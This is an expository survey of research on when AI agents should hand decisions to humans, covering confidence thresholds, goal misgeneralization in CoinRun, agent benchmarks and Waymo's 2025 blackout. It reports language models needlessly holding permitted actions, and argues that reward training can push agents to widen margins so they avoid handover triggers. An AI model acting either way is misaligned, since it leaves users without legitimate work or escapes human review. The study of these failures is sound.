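A threshold based on costs follows Chow's rule, under which the agent asks a person when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of asking plus the person's error rate. The agent therefore asks more often when decisions are harder. This makes better use of the person than asking about a fixed percentage of decisions, provided that the stated error rates are right and the person has time for the busy periods.

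A percentile threshold implies a judgment about how bad it is to ask the operator a question compared with making a mistake, even if nobody has made that judgment deliberately. Suppose the robot asks about its least confident 5% of decisions, and those right at the cut-off have a 30% chance of being wrong. If the operator is never wrong, this threshold is best only if asking a question is 30% as bad as making a mistake. If it is really 15% as bad, the robot is asking too rarely. A designer with a limited number of operator hours can instead raise the assumed badness of a question until the requests fit the hours available.

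The designer has to estimate the threshold from a limited sample, and the threshold that performs best on past cases will usually perform less well on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose thresholds that aimed 5 percentage points above each target. On new cases, 95% of these thresholds met the statistical test for the real target, compared with 46% of those chosen without the extra margin. Even with the margin, the threshold for the agent GLM-5.2 failed this test. It sent only 10.9% of cases to review and reached an estimated 76.2%, but with 375 test cases the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

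Li and colleagues had a similar result when they passed uncertain comparisons from JEV to the more expensive GPT-6 Astra. With about 100 labelled examples, picking the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Picking one by a cautious lower estimate of its accuracy cut the risk to about 5%. In a live test on two new kinds of task, the cautious method matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but sent it 74% of the comparisons. That workload would be much harder for a human reviewer to handle than for a second model.

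### How training changes confidence

Each round of a language model's training can change how readily it admits uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a mix of answerable questions and more than 35,000 unanswerable ones, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't stated. Two models trained for long step-by-step reasoning declined to answer 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. The drop occurred even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of that training.

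Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one family of models after each stage of training. Training on example answers and human preferences mostly made the models better at abstaining, but worse at spotting missing information. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

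The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that such models can internally recognise an unsolvable problem and still fail to abstain. A trigger might therefore recover the lost caution by reading the working as well as the answer. However, when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the working as abstentions, they flagged more answerable questions by mistake. A prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention without that problem.

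Models can also abstain because of how a prompt is written, rather than because they are uncertain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic questions that all had definite answers. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. A meaningless third option, such as "Cerulean", had almost the same effect. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions made little difference. The effect emerged with instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. So adding "ask a person" to an agent's list of actions may by itself cause the agent to ask for help.

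Ling and colleagues reran the questions on which the models had abstained, without the option to abstain, and the models got about 66% right. They describe this as a bias rather than an inability, since guessing would give 50%. The result looks less bad for a handover, because the models did tend to abstain on harder questions. Their accuracy on all the questions was about 79%, which implies roughly 86% on those they had been willing to answer. An agent with a 34% chance of being wrong should ask if asking is 0.15 times as bad as a mistake. The models' explanations were much less useful, since the models attributed at least 94.6% of their abstentions to the question being unanswerable.

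Current models differ considerably in the share of their mistakes they make with high confidence. In Li and colleagues' comparisons, 12% to 21% of JEV's mistakes had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25% to 41% of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra made fewer mistakes overall, but a threshold of 0.9 would miss a larger share of them. In the patient-record audits, the three Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, but none was right on more than 72%.

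### Rewards for finishing alone

A designer who rewards an agent only for completing tasks by itself might teach it to report wider margins. There is a good theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose crossing succeeds 60% of the time in some situation and waiting succeeds 55% of the time. If the robot crosses with probability $p$, its average reward is

$$0.60\,p+0.55\,(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p=1$. Training on this reward therefore pushes the robot towards always crossing and a margin near 1, even though crossing fails 40% of the time. A robot that learns to predict a teacher's choices has no such incentive. If the teacher crossed in 60% of similar cases, its best prediction is 0.60.

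This widening happens with any reward for success, unless the designer adds a term that keeps the probabilities spread out. If asking is one of the actions, rewarding only success without help also favors guessing over asking. When a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and a question earn 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of success has a higher expected reward than asking. If a question earns $1-c$ instead, asking is best whenever the agent's chance of success is below $1-c$, which is Chow's rule with a person who is always right.

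If the trigger runs during training and a handover earns nothing, training directly favors margins above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.10, a robot that gives crossing a probability of 0.52 has a margin of 0.04, so it has to hand over and gets no reward. If it shifts the probability to 0.56, the margin is 0.12 and it keeps whatever it earns by crossing. The robot doesn't need to represent the trigger or plan to avoid it for this shift to happen, because training strengthens whatever earned the reward.

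There is little direct evidence for this argument. The closest result is the drop in abstention that AbstentionBench found after the reward stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correctness bias models towards definite answers, but they measured how often models declined, not how wide their margins were. A direct test would train two copies of an agent, one with no credit for asking and one with fair credit, and compare their calibration and how their error rates vary with autonomy. Until someone runs this test, a designer should assume that a threshold chosen before reward training no longer fits afterwards, and choose it again on fresh cases.

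## Direct comparisons and confident mistakes

Most of the studies described so far compared one trigger with a few others, on tasks that the trigger's designers had chosen. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), a benchmark for comparing many triggers under the same conditions.

In each of its 19 environments, either a novice or an expert can control the agent. Three environments are grid mazes, 11 are video games, and five have a robot arm that follows written instructions. The novice has mastered its training tasks but is tested on different ones, such as larger mazes or harder levels, which the expert handles well. The trigger decides which of them acts at every step, including when the expert gives control back. It has no access to the expert or the new tasks until the test.

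Each expert step carries a penalty, which is a fraction of the expert's average reward per step. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, or 0.2 per step. If the fraction is a half, each expert step loses 0.1 points, so handing over the whole task earns a net 5 points. If the fraction is 1, handing over the whole task earns nothing. The benchmark combines the results at six penalty levels because designers differ in how much they value an expert's time.

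Danesh and colleagues set thresholds without seeing the new tasks by simulating the test on the old ones. A partly trained copy stood in for the novice, and the real novice stood in for the expert. They tried thresholds at every tenth percentile of each score and kept the one that performed best. An engineer could do the same before deploying an agent, but would need a rough idea of how badly the agent will do in the new conditions. The team left out environments where they couldn't produce a suitably weak copy.

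### No clear winner

The team evaluated more than 2,600 policies for switching control, produced by 23 methods. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. If all 23 had been equally good, the top one would probably still have come first in two or three by chance, so these counts give almost no reason to prefer any of them. In five environments the winner was a fixed rule, such as always asking, never asking or tossing a coin at each step.

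Asking for help at random was a strong baseline, and it beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Comparing against it separates the effect of the amount of help from the effect of its timing. An agent that hands over 20% of its steps may do better than an unaided one simply because an expert takes those steps. If it does no better than an agent that hands over a random 20%, its trigger is not a useful guide to when help is needed.

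Danesh and colleagues found that confidence scores, including the margin, clearly beat a novelty detector in 10 environments. The detector, Deep SVDD, learns to enclose the training examples in a tight sphere and treats anything outside it as unfamiliar. They tested only this novelty detector, with its default settings, so the result is weak evidence about novelty detection in general.

They also trained triggers directly on the new tasks, with the real expert present. A designer could rarely do this, but it shows how much room there is for improvement. These triggers did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 of the 19 environments. Choosing the ordinary methods' thresholds on the real test made little difference in most environments, so the weakness seems to lie mainly in the scores. A single cut-off on a single number is probably too simple a rule for deciding when help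 is useful.

The specially trained triggers usually worked better when they could read the raw observation, either alone or together with the novice's internal features and action probabilities. This was true in 15 environments. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to work alone learns little usable information about when it needs help.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), shows how a confidence trigger can fail. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully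 to the right-hand end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could avoid failing by asking for help. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and an expert agent with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step.

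Five triggers used the agent's confidence: the probability or raw score of its most likely action, the probability or raw score of the action it picked, and the entropy of its action probabilities. The team set the thresholds from percentiles of these scores in the original levels. With each of the five triggers, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. The triggers did not differ significantly from one another.

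The requests were poorly timed, however. The agent rarely asked for help when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, which was the one important difference from its training. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had run past the coin. Late help still had some value in CoinRun because a missed coin does not end the game, but it is much less useful when, for example, a robot asks only after delivering a parcel to the wrong house.

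Monitoring the request rate would not have alerted an engineer to the failure either. A threshold at the 20th percentile of the original scores led to requests on about 20% of steps in the changed levels, and other percentiles matched just as closely. The overall distribution of the agent's confidence scores had therefore barely changed, although the agent was now failing at its task.

Asking at random clearly beat all five confidence triggers at the same request rate. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because some random requests come early in the level, before the agent has made its mistake. If the agent spends 10 steps near the coin and asks for help on a random 20% of steps, there is an 89% chance that it asks at least once during those 10 steps. One expert step may not be enough to collect the coin, but a trigger that never fires near the coin provides no help there.

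### Why the coin did not make the agent hesitate

Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, expecting it to flag a misplaced coin as unfamiliar. A version that used the raw image barely improved on the confidence triggers, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. A version that used the agent's internal features did better, but only about as well as requesting help at random. It requested help throughout the level, and the team found no link between its requests and the coin.

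To find out whether a better trigger was possible, they trained two triggers on the changed levels themselves. Both collected far more coins than any other method, and even more than the expert playing alone. The two triggers worked in different ways:

| What the trigger could read | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
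| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

The trigger with the raw image learned to request help when the coin appeared. The trigger with the agent's features learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often was. Both were rewarded for collecting coins, so using information about the coin would have helped the second trigger earn more reward. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. The agent could succeed in training just by running right, so it did not need to represent the coin.

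This explanation fits the results well, though the evidence for it is indirect. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see it would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced the agent's behaviour.

If the explanation is right, the coin could not bring the agent near a decision boundary, because the agent's features and action probabilities would be almost the same with or without a coin ahead. Moving the coin in a flip test would not change the agent's choice. An ensemble would probably not help either, because several agents trained on the same levels could all learn to run right. The value of each action would not be a safe alternative, because Langosco and colleagues found that the part of their agent that estimated future reward had also learned to rely on location.

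The delivery robot could make the same mistake. Suppose every parcel in its training went to the last house on the street, so it learned to drive to the end. Given a parcel for number 9, it drives past the house with a confidence of 0.98. Its confidence drops only at the last house, which is the wrong address.

Closeness to a decision boundary can show that an agent is undecided between actions, but not that it has firmly settled on the wrong goal. Temperature scaling would not fix this, because the agent would still be at least as sure beside the coin as elsewhere. Changing the training can work better. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, presumably because the agent then benefited from learning what a coin looked like.

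The difference between the tasks helps to explain why novelty detection beat confidence in CoinRun but often lost to it in YRC-Bench. Many YRC-Bench tasks were harder versions of familiar ones, which can lower an agent's confidence in its next action. In CoinRun, moving the coin changed the task without making the next action harder to choose.

### Asking when far from anything seen before

An agent can instead ask for help whenever its situation is too far from those where it already knows what a person would do, even if it is confident. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when such a rule can guarantee safety. Their agent starts with no knowledge and is never told how dangerous its actions were. It can learn only by asking a mentor, who shows it what they would do in the current situation.

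The agent's goal is to avoid any irreparable mistake over $T$ steps, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances of avoiding such a mistake at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one.

The central assumption is that a mentor's answer remains nearly as safe in similar situations. Let $\mu_t(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. For any other situation $x'$, Plaut and colleagues assume that

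$$\left|\mu_t(x,m(x))-\mu_t(x,m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The right-hand side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant $L$. Suppose an operator told the delivery robot to cross when the nearest car was 42 metres away, and the nearest car is now 40 metres away. If $L$ is 0.001 per metre, reusing that answer can lower the robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

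This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. In that case, the range of situations is divided into many small sections, and the right action in one section gives no clue to the right action in the next. The agent must therefore guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up.

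They escape this result by also assuming that the mentor follows one of a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are recoverable. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and works as follows:

1. On a random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree with the answer.
2. It picks a candidate policy, favouring those with high weights, and looks up the action that policy proposes.
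3. It finds the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor and records the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Because of the third step, the robot checks more than whether the situation is familiar. Suppose it wants to cross with a car 40 metres away, and it can rely only on past cases within 3 metres of that distance. An operator once told it to wait at 41 metres and to cross at 45. The situation is familiar because the first case differs by only 1 metre, but the case that supports crossing differs by 5, so the robot asks.

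In the proof, learning from the mentor's answers limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits how dangerous each one can be. As $T$ grows, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor approach zero.

Random requests are essential to the method. If $T$ is a million and the robot measures only one thing, the proof allows for about 100,000 random requests and 10,000 prompted by unfamiliar situations, ignoring constant factors. The random requests reveal mistakes that the trigger would have missed, as they do in the methods of Zhao and colleagues and of Kiyani and colleagues.

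*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some actions can't be undone. This is impossible without help, because if one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting failure, an agent can't learn which is which without risking the failure. If the agent has a mentor and similar assumptions hold, its average reward approaches the mentor's and it asks for help less and less often.

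But the requests may become rarer extremely slowly. With $n$ measurements in the agent's state, the limit on requests grows in proportion to $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ in the 2024 paper and $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in the 2025 paper, ignoring smaller factors. The table gives the resulting shares for a million steps, again without constant factors.

| Measurements | Share of steps with a request, 2024 | Share of steps with a request, 2025 | Extra experience needed to halve the 2025 share |
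|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 16 times as many steps |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 64 times as many |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 4.2 million times as many |

These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might ask much less often. But a camera image contains thousands of measurements, and with a state that large, an agent could ask almost all the time and still meet the guarantee. The papers prove that such an agent can exist, but they do not show that it would be practical, and the 2024 paper includes no experiments.

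The guarantee also depends on measuring similarity correctly. In the 2025 paper's example, two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres across, would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure of similarity would have to place the two spots far apart. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need a full description of what makes situations similar, because it only has to recognise unfamiliar ones.

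CoinRun suggests that even this can be hard. The distance between a level with a coin in the middle and one without would have to be large, and neither the pixels nor the agent's features seem to have made it so. The 2024 paper suggests using a novelty detector's score as the distance, but one such detector, Deep SVDD, did no better in CoinRun than asking for help at random. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the theory, since the CoinRun agent did not learn from the expert's answers. An agent that did might have discovered its mistake after a few random requests near the coin.

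### Asking because of the stakes

A trigger can also be based on an action's consequences, as it is in the A2H protocol for actions listed as critical. The delivery robot might always ask a human before leaving a parcel worth more than £500. That rule would stop it from leaving such a parcel at the last house on the street without asking, however high its confidence in the address.

A rule that asks for help with every high-stakes action asks many unnecessary questions, because most of those actions are correct. If the robot chooses the right address for 98% of valuable parcels, it asks 50 questions for every mistake it prevents. Even if the operator never makes a mistake, this is worthwhile only if a wrong delivery is at least 50 times as bad as a question. Someone must also identify the dangerous actions in advance. A stakes rule would probably not have triggered in CoinRun, where running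 past a coin looks like any other move.

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well language models judge when an action needs human input. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) contains 106 descriptions of an agent about to take a workplace action, such as sending an email or making a payment. The model is given the request, the proposed action and the evidence, and must either proceed or hold. Asking a question and seeking approval both count as holding. Of the 106 actions, 56 should proceed and 50 should not, according to the benchmark's own labels.

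Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models held 28.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead and allowed 1.0% of those that should have stopped. The rate of needless holds ranged from 10.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80.4% for GPT-5.4 nano, both with reasoning off. More reasoning reduced the rate for GPT-5.4 nano to 44.6% but increased it for Gemini 3.5 Flash from 16.1% to 33.9%.

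Many of the difficult cases reverse a well-known incident. In one pair, modelled on Australia's Robodebt scheme, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held. In the reversed case, the agent has one notice to send, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the person's eligibility and due process. 24 of the 30 combinations still held, wrongly. Overall, the models were right on 98.5% of the original incidents and 63.8% of the reversed ones.

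The models' caution seems real, but how large it looks depends on the labels. The majority judgment of three human raters matched the benchmark's labels in 87.7% of cases. When the raters' majority judgments replaced those labels, the models held 41.1% of acceptable actions and allowed 0.36% of unacceptable ones, and the gap between original and reversed incidents shrank to about 4 percentage points. This leaves much weaker evidence that resemblance to a famous disaster misled the models.

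The prompt may also have encouraged holding. It instructed the models to ask only when an action was materially risky, and listed signs of risk, such as the action being external, sensitive or costly. A debt notice is arguably all of these, even with signed approval. Serdar and Mertayak did not test other wordings.

If an agent proposed 1,000 actions and 95% were acceptable, these error rates would lead to about 267 needless requests and 50 necessary ones. The share of needless requests would probably be lower in practice, because many of the benchmark's acceptable actions were chosen to look risky. The models made no mistakes on the three that were plainly harmless.

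### A trained guard

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to review each action an agent proposes and choose whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. They ran agents on real office software, including a password store, a ticketing system and a medical-records system, and added cases from five existing benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step using a fixed list of reasons, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

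The list gives five reasons to ask: a missing detail, unclear authority, a serious irreversible effect, several possible targets, and an unchecked assumption about the current state. Only the case of several possible targets closely resembles a tie between actions. In any of the other four cases, an agent might have a wide margin and still need to ask.

The guard gives each of its three decisions a probability. If refusing is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise, it compares executing and asking:

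$$q=\frac{p_{\text{execute}}}{p_{\text{execute}}+p_{\text{ask}}},$$

and executes the action if $q$ reaches a threshold. Suppose the probabilities of executing, asking and refusing are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Then $q$ is 0.67, so the guard asks if the threshold is 0.68 and executes if it is 0.50.

This also tests closeness to a boundary, but the boundary is between acting and asking, and the training labels already take stakes into account. A large payment can fall near this boundary even when there is no doubt about whom to pay. The best-balanced thresholds also rose with the stakes, from 0.38 for the ticketing system to 0.50 for a database and 0.78 for the password store.

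With a threshold of 0.68, the guard made needless requests on 5.1% of the steps it should have executed, and executed 5.0% of the steps on which it should have made a request. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 were 13.5% and 14.8%. Part of the guard's lead may come from its training, which used the same list of reasons that produced the test labels, while the general-purpose models had no training for the task. On an email system absent from the guard's training, its rates of needless and missed requests rose to 16.5% and 7.7%. Opus 4.7 made fewer needless requests on that system (11.5%) but missed more of the necessary ones (20.5%).

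The right decision can also depend on the user. Chen and colleagues built pairs of cases in which a note about the user's preferences reversed the correct decision, for example because a cautious user wanted to confirm every irreversible change. A fixed list of high-stakes actions could not account for these preferences. The guard's accuracy was 88.4% without the notes and 87.0% with them, while GPT-5.5's fell from 69.6% to 52.2%.

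### Disagreement about what counts as needless

Several models took both tests, with strikingly different results. The table uses each model's lowest reasoning setting in SteerBench-Work.

| Model | Needless, SteerBench-Work | Missed, SteerBench-Work | Needless, Safety Sentry | Missed, Safety Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 2% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.9% | 0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
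| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 0% | 8.7% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.7% | 2% | 6.1% | 47.0% |

The models look overcautious in one test and, for the most part, reckless in the other. Some of the difference comes from the cases, since many of the actions that should be held in SteerBench-Work are notorious disasters, while Safety Sentry's test includes everyday problems such as two files with the same name. The tests also count errors differently, because Safety Sentry records refusals separately from requests.

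But the two teams also disagree about when a person is needed. SteerBench-Work counts a request to the user as an error once there is signed evidence. Safety Sentry lists large payments and public announcements as deserving a final confirmation even when they are authorised on paper. The same question to a user could therefore be needless in one test and necessary in the other. A designer has to settle that disagreement before using either error rate to choose a trigger.

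Neither study compares a trigger based only on confidence with one based only on stakes, so which works better for language-model agents remains untested. In principle the two should work well together, because confidence can pick out doubtful cases among routine actions and a stakes rule can protect against a few serious mistakes that the agent makes confidently.

### What simulated experts leave untested

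The experts in YRC-Bench and the CoinRun study were programs that took over instantly and performed as well at the end of a long session as at the start. In the two tests of language models, nobody answered, so the tests measured whether a model asked but not whether an answer would have prevented harm.

YRC-Bench doesn't penalize switches of control, which probably favors random asking in particular. An agent that hands over a random 20% of 1,000 steps makes about 160 separate handovers, with the expert in control for an average of 1.25 steps each time. The benchmark gives these the same total penalty as one uninterrupted takeover of 200 steps. A program loses nothing by switching, but a person would have to work out what was happening each time. Random asking could easily lose its advantage if each switch were penalized, although a few random requests would still help find confident mistakes.

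The best method can also depend on how good the expert is. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) compared five ways for a learning agent to use an existing controller, such as an aircraft's autopilot, during training. On a simulated flying task, the best method was to let the controller act alone for the first part of training and the agent act alone after that. This method was also the most fragile of the five when the team made the controller worse. Their experts were controllers rather than people, but a trigger chosen using a flawless simulated expert could similarly turn out to be a poor choice when a fallible person has to respond.

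## What requests cost the people who answer them

Unlike the simulated experts in these benchmarks, a person who answers a robot's request loses time in switching to the robot and back to their own work, as well as in helping it. *ThriftyDAgger* expresses this supervisor burden as

$$B = C(L+I),$$

where $C$ is the number of times control passes to the person, $L$ is the time lost each time in switching there and back, and $I$ is the average number of actions the person then takes. One action counts as one unit of time.

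Suppose the delivery robot hands over control 10 times in a shift. Each handover adds 8 units of burden for switching and 1 for each of the operator's 4 actions, so the total burden is 10 × (8 + 4) = 120. If the robot instead hands over 4 times and the operator takes 12 actions each time, the total is 4 × (8 + 12) = 80. The operator takes 48 actions instead of 40, but switching adds only 32 units instead of 80. A study that counted only the operator's actions would wrongly rank the second arrangement as more burdensome.

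The longer handovers are better here whenever switching takes more than about 1.3 units. Switching might take less than that for an operator who sits at an open screen and presses one of two buttons, and short handovers would then be better.

### Two thresholds instead of one

A trigger with one threshold can cause many short handovers when its score hovers around it. Suppose the delivery robot hands over when its margin is below 0.10 and takes control back when the margin rises above 0.10. At a busy junction, its margin over five moments is 0.09, 0.11, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.09, so it hands over three times. If the robot waited for a margin of 0.30 before taking control back, it would hand over only once.

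*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds a second threshold to SafeDAgger. The robot still hands over control when it predicts a large difference between its action and the person's, but it takes control back only when the difference is below a stricter threshold. The person is already acting at that point, so the robot can compare their action with the one it would have taken instead of predicting the difference.

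In a physical test, a robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line it up and fold it into a triangle. A person helped through a point-and-click screen. The table gives totals for ten trials and counts switches in both directions.

| Handover rule | Successful trials | Switches | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

If one switch takes as long as 4 actions, the burden is 53 × 4 + 34 = 246 for SafeDAgger and 21 × 4 + 43 = 127 for LazyDAgger. LazyDAgger's burden is lower whenever a switch takes longer than 0.28 actions, as almost any real switch would.

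The longer handovers also made the help more useful. SafeDAgger often returned control to the robot before the person had got the cloth through the difficult stage, and five of its eight failures came from running out of permitted actions. But a second threshold can't prevent failures that happen because the robot doesn't request help when its action is very different from the person's. These accounted for SafeDAgger's other three failures and both of LazyDAgger's.

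The benefit was less certain in three simulated walking and running tasks, where a program played the supervisor. LazyDAgger cut the number of switches by 46% to 79% compared with SafeDAgger. On the task with the smallest cut, however, it used so many more supervisor actions that it reduced the burden only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions. With faster switches, SafeDAgger was less of a burden, but its shorter interventions did not teach the robot that task as well.

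### Sharing a few people among many robots

When a small team supervises many robots, helping one means leaving another without help. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score at each step and sends each free person to the highest-scoring robot that has no helper. A person who starts helping must stay for a minimum time, so small changes in the scores don't send them back and forth between robots. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free.

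To compare ways of setting priorities, they measure the return on human effort. With $M$ people and $N$ robots, this is the expected value of

$$\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward}}{1+\text{total human time}}.$$

One rule for assigning human help sends people first to robots that can't continue, such as those that have fallen over, then to the most uncertain robots, and then to those most at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, the rule leaves fallen robots where they are, because people can do more good by teaching a weak policy than by repeatedly picking up the robots it controls.

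With 100 simulated robots and 10 simulated supervisors, this rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. Its lead was smaller when the robots had to turn a cube in one hand. Hoque and colleagues suspect the task was too hard for the robots to do alone, so resetting them promptly just gave them more chances to drop the cube.

The lead was also small in a test with four real robot arms and two remote helpers. People sometimes chose arbitrarily between equally good ways to push a block, which raised the robots' uncertainty. A fleet that ranks its robots by uncertainty can therefore send a helper to a robot with two good options while another robot needs help.

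*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) reduces these false alarms by comparing how two policies rate the whole range of actions, not just the action each one picks. If both policies rate left and right as equally good, they agree, even if one picks left and the other right. On a simulated cube-stacking task with several different experts, the fleet completed an average of 26.7 tasks with this method and 7.0 with an older one based on ensemble disagreement. The older method also used a simpler type of policy, so the new comparison may not explain the whole difference.

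A third version kept the new type of policy but assigned helpers at random, and it completed no tasks. Random asking was hard to beat in YRC-Bench, where an expert was always available, but it is probably a much worse strategy when ten helpers have to cover a hundred robots.

Fleet-DAgger assumes that people understand each robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots without losing time. These assumptions set $L$ to zero in the burden formula. Its results are therefore better evidence about which robots to help first than about how many robots one person can supervise.

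### When requests arrive faster than answers

Suppose 20 operators support 800 vehicles and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the operators can answer 40 requests a minute in total. If each vehicle sends a request every 30 minutes, about 27 requests arrive each minute, and the operators are busy two-thirds of the time. If each vehicle sends one every 10 minutes, 80 requests arrive each minute, twice as many as the operators can answer.

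Delays begin before the operators reach their limit. If requests arrive at random and answer times average 30 seconds but vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 0.3 seconds at 27 requests a minute. At 38 requests a minute, which is still within the operators' capacity, the average wait is 23 seconds.

Above the limit, the queue keeps growing until enough vehicles are waiting to slow it down, because a waiting vehicle doesn't send another request. If each vehicle drives for 10 minutes between requests, about 250 of the 800 would be stopped after the first 10 minutes. The number would eventually settle at about 400, and each request would then take about 10 minutes to resolve.

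A threshold that works well for one vehicle can fail across a fleet. A question that delays a vehicle by 30 seconds when operators are free may delay it by 10 minutes in a busy hour, along with every vehicle behind it in the queue. A designer could raise the assumed penalty for asking as the queue grows, so that vehicles ask only about the more doubtful or dangerous decisions when operators are busy.

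### The San Francisco blackout

These calculations assume that vehicles request help independently of one another. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark at once. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in the city, described what happened in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer, which usually comes quickly. During one outage, the first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service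 and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Not all the stops involved dark traffic lights. Waymo says the total may include cars caught in ordinary congestion or behind other stationary vehicles, so it is an upper limit on the number of long stops caused by slow answers.

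The cars handled most of the dark lights successfully. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. It explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first began operating, and was now revising them to suit a larger fleet. A request rate that is harmless with a few dozen cars can overwhelm the operators if the fleet grows faster than their team.

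Many of the requests were also versions of the same question. Even after an assistant knew that the power was out across a district, each car there had to send a separate request about its own junction. Waymo has since addressed this by letting staff mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests, and by adding an alert that warns the company when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase.

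People outside Waymo also lost a lot of time to the delays. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

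SFMTA warns that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded. Even so, the dispatchers' calls show that the burden formula is incomplete. It includes the time of the person who answers the machine, but not that of the firefighter who has to move it or the dispatcher who waits for someone to pick up the phone.

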